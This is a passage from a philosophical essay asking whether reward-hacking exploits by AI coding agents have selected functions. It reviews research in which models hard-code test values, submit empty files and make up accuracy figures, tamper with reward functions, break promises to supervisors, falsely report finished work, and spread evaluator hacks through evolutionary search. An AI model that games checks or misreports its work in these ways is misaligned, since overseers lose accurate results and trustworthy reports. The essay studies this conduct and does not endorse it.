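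Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, proposes a different tie-breaker, with the example of the neurons dragonflies use to track prey. If the prey are always mosquitoes, several of their properties, such as being small and being nutritious, help explain why the tracking system spread. Artiga picks the property that best explains why the others occur together. Here that property is being a mosquito, because it explains why the prey are small and nutritious, while their size doesn't explain why they are mosquitoes.

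Artiga's proposal is about what brain states represent, but one can try it on the postage programs. If training had rewarded only honest programs, every rewarded program would have been correct, returned the expected prices and passed. Correctness explains the other two properties, so by Artiga's rule training would have selected for correctness. But training also rewarded hard-coded programs, which were not correct. The rewarded programs therefore share only the other two properties, and returning the expected prices explains passing. By this rule, training selected the agent for returning what the tests expect. Stalling returns nothing on 180 orders, so on those orders it does not do what training selected for.

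So Millikan's least detailed explanation and Artiga's rule both point to a description narrower than "passing the check", at least for this agent, because training rewarded only one type of exploit. If training had also rewarded the agent for editing tests, ending a program with a success code before the tests ran, and replacing the shell with a dummy, the rewarded programs would all have exploited something the grader failed to check, but they would not all have returned the expected values. The more varied the exploits that training rewarded, the stronger the case that a new exploit continues what earlier ones were doing.

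A variety of exploits would not show that the agent has a general disposition, because it could have learned each one separately. To look for a common mechanism, an experimenter could give the agent fifty checkers, each with a different flaw that it had never met, much as a biologist might put a chameleon on fifty backgrounds. If each exploit fitted the flaw in its checker, the agent would have a general ability to find such flaws. Because an ability need not be a selected function, the experimenter would also need a patched control to check that rewards for exploits explain the ability. The experimenter could also disable the parts of the network that drive hard-coding. If new exploits disappeared while honest coding continued, that would be good evidence that one mechanism produced both kinds of exploit.

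Even then, behaviour is more direct evidence of what an agent does than of what selection favoured it for. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which enjoy the sight of red because of a mutation. Each morning they climb a hill to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, Pietroski says, these kimu would walk straight to it. He concludes that they want to see red. Millikan replies that what matters is why the disposition spread, and it spread because it kept kimu away from snorf. Like the red flag, the fifty checkers would show what the agent responds to now, but someone who agreed with Millikan would still ask for the training records.

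There may also be no single right description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman accepts this for the frog, arguing that the indeterminacy is mild and resembles ordinary vagueness. If the same is true of some coding agents, there is no fact about whether their new exploits inherit a function. Both the claim that new exploits have no function and the objection to it would then be too strong for those agents.

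### Do rewarded exploits lead to new ones?

According to the objection, training selects a general disposition to do whatever passes a check. If so, trained models should exploit kinds of flaws that were absent from training. Several experiments bear on this prediction, though none was designed to settle a question about functions.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each before and after reasoning training. This training consisted partly or wholly of reinforcement learning on problems that included mathematics and coding. The exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170% across the pairs. The rise was smallest in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already learned from the outputs of other reasoning models.

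The researchers used eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the model worked as a customer service agent and had to share a link where customers could rate it. A model gamed this by leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, it had to record sales on the last day of the quarter and could reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. Training on mathematics and code probably did not reward models for hiding rating links. Even so, the exploit rate rose by an average of 43% in the non-coding settings, compared with 301% in the coding ones.

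This pattern fits a general disposition, but greater capability explains part of it. Some of the earlier models struggled in the more complicated settings, such as working through files at a command line, so they never reached an exploit. Capability is a weaker explanation for the two multiple-choice settings, which required almost no skill. In one, the model was told which wrong answer would score highest and only had to choose it. In the other, it chose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would bring more reward. Averaged over the models, exploitation rose in all but one of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of these two.

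The researchers could not separate the effect of reinforcing exploits from the effect of the general reasoning style that such training produces. On the selected-effects theory, if training rewarded a varied set of exploits, a new one may inherit a function from whatever they had in common. But if training rewarded only careful, persistent reasoning about legitimate problems, a new exploit may be a by-product of that reasoning.

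### DeepSeek's two models

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Both models worked in a sealed computer environment on four kinds of task: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing files. Every task had an honest solution, unlike the tasks in ImpossibleBench. Thaman's software replayed each model's commands and file changes and applied fixed rules to detect exploits.

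V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in every kind of task.

| Task | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log searches | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up code | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing files | 0.5% | 13.5% |

One of R1-Zero's exploits looks a lot like stalling. R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that would check its submission and found that the program never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file and made up plausible accuracy figures. The exploit fitted this checker's flaw, as a bee's dance fits the position of the nectar. The benchmark does not show which exploits DeepSeek's training had rewarded, so it cannot establish whether this one was new to R1-Zero.

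Capability does not explain the gap well. R1-Zero completed 81.2% of the tasks and V3 completed 77.8%, a small difference compared with the twentyfold difference in exploits. Among the other models Thaman tested, OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and used exploits in 11.8% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and used none on the standard tasks. A model can therefore be very good at these tasks without using exploits. However, completing tasks and noticing flaws in checkers are not quite the same skill, and Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 4.5 specifically not to use the flaws it noticed.

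V3's training on good answers may also explain part of the gap, since it could have suppressed a tendency to exploit that the shared base model already had. R1-Zero, which had no such training, might then exploit more often even if reinforcement learning had added little. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the base model, not just in reinforcement learning. Testing the base model itself would help, if it could use the tools well enough.

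V3 had the tendency to some degree. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the available exploits unchanged, V3's exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. None of the 13 models exploited less on the harder versions. These results fit a disposition to pass by whichever route is easier, but they also fit a model that tries to do the task and cuts corners when it gets stuck.

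### Training on exploits directly

Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on exploits, because the developers were trying to teach the models to reason. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on a large set of low-stakes reward hacks. According to Thaman's summary, the models then hacked in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. This is more direct evidence that learning some exploits can lead to others.

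Hacking by models that learned from written examples of it is weaker evidence of a selected disposition. Training pushed these models towards the text of the examples, whether or not the hacks would have worked. On Shea's account, correction towards a given answer can create functions, so the models may have acquired the function of producing that kind of answer. On Garson's account, it is hard to see how hacking could have acquired the function of raising a score, since no hack outlasted the alternatives by raising one.

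*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) did use rewards, and Denison and colleagues' models went from gaming tasks to rewriting their own reward functions, though rarely. The objection depends on this kind of step, because only a broad description covers both gaming and tampering. The low rate does not rule out a derived function, since a chameleon may rarely visit a blue rock and its blue skin there would still be for hiding. Still, if training had selected the models for raising their reward by any available means, we would expect them to have used such a direct one more often, unless they seldom noticed it or something else held them back.

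Spill-over through shared weights could also produce all of these results, even if training selected no mechanism for producing new exploits. Spill-over should usually be strongest where the new situation resembles training, which fits the much larger rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in coding tasks. But a general disposition learned mostly from coding might also operate mostly in coding, so the larger rise is consistent with both explanations.

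A better case to study is the variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that attacked the simulated Hugging Face after Anthropic had trained it to exploit flawed environments. If that training rewarded many different exploits, a narrow description such as "hard-coding" would not cover them, and the break-in could have inherited the function of getting past a check. Anthropic has the environments and the weights, so it could find out how varied the rewarded exploits were and whether disabling whatever produced them also stops the break-ins.

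## Whether trained models pursue reward

A reward-seeker is a model that chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. If training had turned the coding agent into one, that single selected disposition would account for every exploit, old or new. Stalling would be a product of reward-seeking, much as a bee's dance for a new spot is a product of its dance mechanism. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training by reward will probably not produce such agents.

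### The trash and the button

Turner points out that a reward strengthens the actions that led to it whether or not the agent knows or cares about reward. Because the word "reward" suggests pleasure, he proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater".

Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. The AI's network is presumably processing information about trash then, so each press strengthens routines such as grasping whatever its trash detector picks out. Later the AI learns that the button causes these updates and that it could press the button itself. Turner questions whether it would, since past presses strengthened routines for dealing with trash but none for getting the button pressed. An AI that aims at tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press buttons, and less trash would end up in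 the can.

Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. If someone eats pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and the person comes to care a little more about reward. Turner expects trained agents to have some weak aims of this kind, but not to have reward as their main aim. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward.

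### What selection for reward selects

Turner argues that even though training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it doesn't follow that they will try to get it. The same reasoning would imply that people try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they pass on, including through relatives), because evolution selected our ancestors for it. Yet people want food, sex and friends, and few try to maximise their genetic fitness.

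He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. This example raises the same problem about wants that the frog example raises about functions.

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that if they applied to people, learning could force anyone to cross the world for cocaine, because the drug's high value would spread back through every step of the journey. The theorems assume that the learner explores enough to discover such rewards. Real agents don't explore that much, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

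In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without building a model of the world and searching it for plans. He accepts that an idealised agent that explicitly searches for the plan with the most reward is a reward maximiser. The reward training described so far adjusts a language model's action probabilities directly, so the essay still covers the coding agent.

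### Better scores and other replies

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Turner had left out a strong reason to expect reward-seeking. Once a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking. The two approaches would score equally only if reward matched the task perfectly, which Christiano calls an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like most.

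The postage tasks fit this objection. On the hard ones, an agent that insists on honest code earns less reward than one that is willing to hard-code, so training would weaken the aim of writing correct code. It wouldn't weaken the aim of making the tests pass, because that aim earns exactly as much as the aim of getting reward. Christiano's argument counts against aims that earn less than reward-seeking, but it gives no reason to prefer reward-seeking to an aim that earns the same.

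Steve Byrnes, another researcher, thought the order of events matters. In an agent's first few successes, reward and task completion may coincide, and the agent could come to like either or both. If it comes to like completing the task and can foresee how further training would affect it, it may avoid experiences that would change its aims. Byrnes would weaken Turner's claim from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't *necessarily*" try to.

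Christiano was also unconvinced by the comparison with people. He argued that human brains do much besides learning from reward, so human indifference to reward is weak evidence about AI. He thought people do want something fairly close to genetic fitness, such as healthy grandchildren, and would want it more under further selection.

A different objection comes from meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns as it runs. Model-free training can produce a policy that follows reward in this way. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the network has no memory, model-free training teaches it to pull left, and it keeps pulling left after someone freezes its weights and swaps the levers. Suppose a second network is trained the same way, except that it can see its past rewards and the levers swap from time to time.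 After a swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch to the other, even with its weights frozen.

So the restriction to model-free methods does not rule out reward-seekers. The example does less damage to Turner's main thesis, because the lever game has no task apart from getting reward and so cannot show whether the network would give up a finished task for reward. A deployed language model also gets no reward to observe, although test results and scores can serve as substitutes.

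### Turner's revision

As reports of reward hacking multiplied, people asked Turner whether they refuted his thesis. His reply, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. One is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. The other is specification gaming, which his thesis was never about and which accounts for almost all observed reward hacking. He counts the rarity of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as support for his thesis.

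Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because he has withdrawn one argument against it. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the agent had learned anything about reward, whereas people come to value their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model learns about reward from its training text before it receives any. Its reasoning can therefore refer to its grader from the start, and reward can strengthen that reasoning. The training text also contains the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, which the model may act out.

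He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser, and he says what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to demonstrate a trained system that

(a) chooses a higher reward signal without task completion over task completion without one, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks,

(b) does so because of standard reinforcement learning, not because of instructions or demonstrations, and

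(c) tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the behaviour does not come from text about misbehaving AIs.

In Jose and Stastny's environment, where correct programs failed the tests, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. In that environment at least, they reliably chose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward, as Turner's 2022 definition requires. Condition (c) excludes these models because they only gamed the tests. But it would also exclude a model that chose every action for the sake of reward and never had a chance to tamper, which Turner counts as a reward optimiser.

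### Three ways to earn the same reward

The disagreement with Christiano is partly about whether high reward reveals an agent's motives. On Alex Mallen's "behavioral selection model" of training, it does not. Mallen, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises the model in Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers*. Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, which is some part of an AI's processing that influences what the AI does. Training favours a pattern if the actions it leads to cause training to keep it. Mallen asks which patterns would do best and describes three families.

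*Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* seek reward as a means to something that selection would let them achieve later, such as long-term power. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour in combination.

A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge would all hard-code the postage prices. The fitness-seeker would do it for the reward, and the schemer would do it because a failure might lead training to change its aims. The kludge might simply have a habit of copying values from tests. All three get the same reward, so the reward doesn't lead training to strengthen one motive over the others. Mallen thinks the outcome depends on other things, such as whether one simple goal is easier to learn than a collection of habits. A schemer also needs an extra step of reasoning, which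 is to seek reward only while it serves the long-term goal. That step makes no difference during training, so it might disappear.

Luck early in training may also affect a model's motives. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Two models could get the same rewards from the same tasks and still end up with different motives.

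Mallen also argues that reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker. An agent could care about the reward for a whole attempt, or about the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, both agents behave the same way. A third kind of agent, the influence-seeker, wants its own way of thinking to keep controlling the model after release, and would give up reward to achieve this.

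To tell some of these apart, Mallen suggests that a developer could honestly offer a model control of its own training process inside a sealed container. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum even if the company will then never release the model, whereas an influence-seeker should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Mallen thinks it may well not.

### When thinking about the grader pays

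The toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) concerns when reinforcement learning would favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In each training environment, the average reward is

*J* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*.

Here *p* is the probability that an attempt includes reward-seeking reasoning, *s* is the average reward when it does, and *l* is the average reward when it does not. The skill gap is *s* − *l*. Increasing *p* raises the overall average reward only while this gap is positive.

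Suppose the coding agent passes 60% of tasks when it thinks about the grader and 40% when it doesn't, but thinks about the grader in only one attempt in a thousand. It then gets far more practice at working without such thoughts. If that practice raises *l* to 60% before *p* has grown much, training stops favoring reward-seeking.

Under the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for postage tasks may be useless elsewhere, but thinking about the grader can help wherever there is one. Suppose there are 101 environments, and training in each strengthens reward-seeking in every other environment half as much as in its own. Reward-seeking then grows 51 times as fast as in one environment (1 + 100 × 0.5), while local tricks improve no faster than before. The rarer the reasoning is at first, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to overtake local tricks,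 and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

This is a hypothesis, and the essay calls for experiments to test it. The model divides attempts into two classes and assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. As a commenter pointed out, arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, and it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could favour such broad skills instead.

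### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Rogero reports Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Some models also write about their graders, but Turner notes that a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of saying "do well", an imitation of how AIs talk in books, a step towards some other goal, or a real wish for reward. OpenAI found that by the end of one training run, a model's reasoning about oversight was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

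Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this problem by changing what a model believes and observing how its behavior changes. They began with a harmless choice of coding style. Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The researchers trained one copy of a model on about 9,200 synthetic documents, half describing graders that reward comprehensions and half describing users who prefer loops. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is favoring what graders reward over what users prefer.

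The opposed preferences are essential. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it, so a model could write comprehensions to please users.

The team applied the method to several stages of OpenAI's o3 training, all before safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose as reinforcement learning went on, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

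They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage.

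This is good evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it thought a grader wanted, but it does not meet Turner's conditions. Following the grader in this test meant finishing the task, so the model never had to choose between the task and the reward. One transcript comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But the researchers picked that transcript by hand. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, so some of Mallen's schemers would count as reward-seekers.

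Training on exploits seems to increase reward-seeking. A version of GPT-OSS 120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack sided with the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The increase was much smaller for a Kimi K2.5 model that had learned hacking less strongly. But Højmark and colleagues stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, that hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model can learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped without considering its grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it thinks good behaviour will be rewarded.

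Everyday use suggests that models are messier than pure reward-seekers. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that on large tasks that were hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts and said they had finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He calls this seeking *apparent success*, and suspects that much of it comes from a kludge of habits that did well in training. These are one researcher's impressions from unusually demanding work, but they fit Mallen's third family better than his first.

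### Motives and functions

Reward changes a model only through past updates. Turner concludes from this that a trained model need not *want* reward. The same fact is the basis of the argument about novel exploits, whose conclusion is that a behaviour has the *function* of getting reward only if rewards for behaviour of that type helped to establish it.

Whether a model wants reward and whether its exploits have a function are separate questions. On the selected-effects theory, sexual desire presumably has the function of leading to reproduction, yet a couple using contraception can feel it without wanting a child. Similarly, Turner could be right that no model trained so far wants reward, and hard-coding would still have the function of passing tests. A model might also want reward because of stories it read in pretraining. Turner would then be wrong about its motives, but the exploits it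 first found after training would still lack a function.

Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | Hard-coding, which training reinforced | Stalling, which is new |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not seek reward | Has a function from its own history | Has no function, unless another selected mechanism produced it |
| The agent seeks reward | Has a function from its own history, and perhaps another from the seeking | Has a derived function if training selected the seeking |

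If the agent hard-codes out of habit, only the history of rewards determines whether the habit has a function. The habit has one even though the agent never thinks about reward, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without having any goals.

If the agent is a reward-seeker, its hard-coding could come from the same habit, from a calculation about the grader, or from both. An experimenter could use documents to convince the agent that graders now read the code and reject copied values. The agent should then stop hard-coding if it was calculating, but continue if it was acting from habit. The hard-coding has a function either way, because training rewarded that type of exploit.

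The claim that novel exploits have no function is strongest for stalling by an agent that does not seek reward. The agent reads the checker, notices the gap and uses it, and it has no wish for reward that would connect this with anything training rewarded. But an aim close to reward, though not reward itself, could provide that connection. One commenter on Turner's later essay thinks that models like o3 want to "solve the task", and will do odd new things for it that training never rewarded. For such a model, "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people intended, so tampering with test code may count as solving it. If training selected an aim that broad, stalling could inherit a function from it even though Turner was right.

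### The reward-seeker's new exploit

The hard case is an agent that stalls because it seeks reward. Suppose that in training the agent often worked out what its grader would accept and did that, and that this way of choosing became common because it earned reward. This way of choosing then has the relational function of producing whatever action the grader will reward. When the agent reads the warehouse checker and decides to stall, it chooses in the same way, so stalling inherits the function of getting reward.

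The earlier defence, that training selected only a habit of returning expected values, does not work if the model is a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker hard-coded because it expected that to be rewarded, and it stalls for the same reason. If training selected for doing whatever the model expects to be rewarded, that selection would cover both exploits, and even one as different as rewriting the checker.

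So whether an exploit has a function depends on where the agent's reward-seeking came from. If the agent picked it up from text about AIs and reward did nothing to spread it, the exploit has no selected function to inherit. The same is true if reward-seeking spread only because shared weights linked it to something else that earned reward. A prompt can also supply the aim, as when Gerson and Aditya told their models to get the highest score they could. In that case an exploit might inherit a function from the habit of following instructions, which training also rewards.

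In terms of the toy model, training selected reward-seeking only if thinking about reward earned more than not thinking about it, and became more common for that reason. The rise that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is consistent with this, but they had no comparison run in which thinking about the grader brought no advantage. They also review stronger evidence from Anthropic. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training, and when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, and training could have strengthened it for that reason. This doesn't prove that the model sought reward, since a model might also think about a grader to work out what a user wants.

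The reward-seeker's stalling in the warehouse can have the function of getting reward even though the weights are fixed and no reward will come. A function does not depend on whether circumstances allow a thing to perform it. For example, a bee's dance is for sending other bees to nectar even if a beekeeper has just removed the flowers.

The claim about novel exploits is therefore safest where Turner is right, because the hard case arises only in models that seek reward. Real models may be mixed cases. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen expects much of the danger to come from models that are only partly fitness-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues think a model may reason about graders on coding tasks while relying on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. The same model could then find one new exploit that has a derived function and another that does not.

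## Selection that goes on after training ends

Selection can continue after the developer fixes the weights, contrary to the argument's assumption. A frozen model can try several things and keep whichever works, other software can keep the model's best outputs, and the developer can train the next model on records of what this one did. In each case, stalling might persist because it scores well, even though the weights that first produced it never change.

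### Trial and error within a session

So far, the warehouse agent has read the checker, seen the gap and stalled without trying anything else. Suppose instead that it can run the checker but not read it. It writes three packing programs. One scores 64% and another 71%. The third has a bug that makes it loop forever on the harder orders, and it scores 100%. The agent keeps the third program and deletes the others. The programs vary, and one outlasts the rest because of its score.

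In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what models do in such a session when the feedback is wrong. A model wrote a program for a competition problem, saw the result of one visible test that the program had failed, and revised the program, for up to eight rounds. In each of 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two visible tests. For example, if the task were to add two numbers, the model might see that 1 + 1 should give 7 and 3 + 4 should give 2. The hidden tests, which measured real success, stayed correct. The models could change their own code but not the tests.

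All six models did worse on the hidden tests as the rounds went on, and for most of them the largest drop came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, but with correct feedback it kept improving. This comparison works like patching a training environment. The weights were the same and the problems were nearly the same, so the test results must have influenced which programs the model kept.

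Chen and colleagues sorted the bad revisions into types. Some hard-coded the false answers, and others adjusted the program's general logic to fit them. The most common type in most models was "semantic drift", in which the model changed its program to solve a different problem, often after concluding that it had misread the original one. Such a revision is still an exploit if it passes the false test and fails the task, because an exploit doesn't require an intention to cheat.

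GPT-5 often changed its program to suit a false test and changed it back when a correct test failed in the next round, so those revisions did not outlast any others. Claude's errors more often built up. Because the model saw only failing tests, it had no further reason to change a revision that passed its false test. The revision's success would then help to explain why it stayed.

Garson's theory requires items that last longer than others because of what they do. Storing an attempt in the context window, the text available to the model, doesn't by itself select it, since the window holds failed attempts as well as successful ones. The better candidates are the program in the working file and an approach that the model returns to. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a method that makes such returns more likely by putting summaries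 of earlier attempts into the prompt, each tagged 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The model can then build on the successful ideas without a change to its weights.

Garson also requires a few rounds of selection, which can happen in a long session. Suppose the firm gives the agent orders from twelve warehouses, one after another. The agent stalls by accident at the first and stalls again at the others because the first stall scored 100%. By the fifth warehouse, stalling has much the same history as a habit an animal repeats because it brought food.

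In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can acquire functions "on-the-fly" from its prompt. In one example, a prompt pairs colour names with numerical codes, and the model must give the code for a new colour. They think this gives the model a standard it can meet or miss, although the function disappears when the session ends. They count this as real learning, citing work that found it functionally equivalent to adjusting the weights. They also say that, on some leading theories, learning can create functions without selection.

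Their example has no competing attempts, so it fits Shea's account better than Garson's. The warehouse session is a stronger case here because the agent drops some programs and keeps another.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts a related proposal, that fine-tuning on human ratings gives a model's states their meaning. He finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could make this difference when earlier training accounts for most of the model's ability. A similar doubt about in-context functions would have little force. On the selected-effects theory, a thing's function depends on why that particular thing is still there, and a brief process can explain this for one program even if it explains almost nothing about the model's abilities.

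The weights still affect what a session selects. Chen and colleagues trained two small open models to revise programs, rewarding revisions that passed correct hidden tests. After training, hacking errors under false feedback rose from 61 to 196 in one model and from 229 to 855 in the other. GPT-5 counted the errors, and it had agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples. Training had apparently made the models rely more on test results, which helped when the results were correct.

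### Search that keeps the best output

In best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws *n* answers from a model and returns the one that an evaluator scores highest. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing the exploit with the top score, the search returns that exploit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible answers. The rarest has a probability of 0.005 and gets a perfect score of 1, but its true quality is only 0.1. His formula gives these results:

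| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 |

A little search helps because it mostly finds good answers. With much more search, the exploit turns up almost every time, even though the model is no more likely than before to write it on any one attempt.

The answer the search returns has outlasted its rivals because of its score, but only in a single round. It is doubtful whether that meets Garson's criterion. Evolutionary search is a clearer case because it has many rounds, and the winners of each round shape the next.

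*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search, which the company Sakana AI built for CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A language model first translates an operation from ordinary machine-learning code into a kernel. In each later round, several models propose four new kernels, and an evaluator checks their results against the original code and times them. The next prompt can include up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, for the models to improve on. The search thus varies the kernels, then keeps and builds on those that the evaluator judges correct and fast.

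The search also found a flaw in the evaluator. According to Lange and colleagues, a "memory exploit" let the search avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. An outside user who tested the kernels helped them discover the exploit, and they then tightened the evaluator. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one way to cheat on KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana used. KernelBench runs the reference program first, so a kernel run afterwards can reuse the reference's results instead of computing its own.

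In Sakana's follow-up study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a later version of the search on 200 tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Exploits do not explain the whole drop, because some of the excluded tasks merely had a slow reference program that was easy to beat.

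Suppose one kernel avoids the check by luck, gets a high score and goes into the next prompt, and the models copy its trick into new kernels. The trick has no function in the first kernel. After a few rounds, that kernel's descendants contain the trick because it got their ancestors high scores, so in them its function is to get past the evaluator. If the models instead find the trick independently each time, none of these kernels inherits it, and this history gives it no function. The kernels that a search stores could help distinguish these cases.

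This kind of descent fits Millikan's theory better than adjusting weights does, because later kernels contain code copied from earlier ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent read each candidate that passes, and bars any hacks the agent finds from becoming parents. A barred hack leaves no descendants, so it never acquires a function in that search.

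Exploits are common in searches of this kind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system, and found that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One mathematician reported that the system had invented a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

A search can also select among versions of the program that surrounds a model and runs its commands. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that one such search, on a task of repairing security flaws, repeatedly kept versions with details of the practice problems built in. One version assumed that every flaw was the same kind of memory error, reached through the same piece of text-decoding code. The researchers restored the scoring files after every revision, so later versions could inherit this kind of gaming but not any tampering with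 those files.

Prompts can contain exploits too. Wahi cites an automatic search that revised the instructions for a model that looked for defects. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge was more likely to pass, but the model did not identify defects any more precisely. If the search kept those instructions because they raised the pass rate, and built on them, their wording could acquire the function of getting explanations past the judge.

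### Records that train the next model

A developer can also use records of a released model's work to train its successor. The recorded sessions vary, and the successor may learn some of the habits in them. Whether this counts as selection for a high score depends on how the developer chooses the records.

Suppose the coding agent stalls in 9% of packing jobs, and that 30% of its honest programs also score 100%. The company keeps only sessions that scored 100% and trains the next model to imitate them. Out of 1,000 sessions, it keeps 90 that stalled and 273 honest ones, so about 25% of the training examples are stalled sessions. If each new model stalls as often as its examples do, the next model stalls in 25% of jobs, and repeating the process raises the rate to 52% and then 79% in the two models after it.

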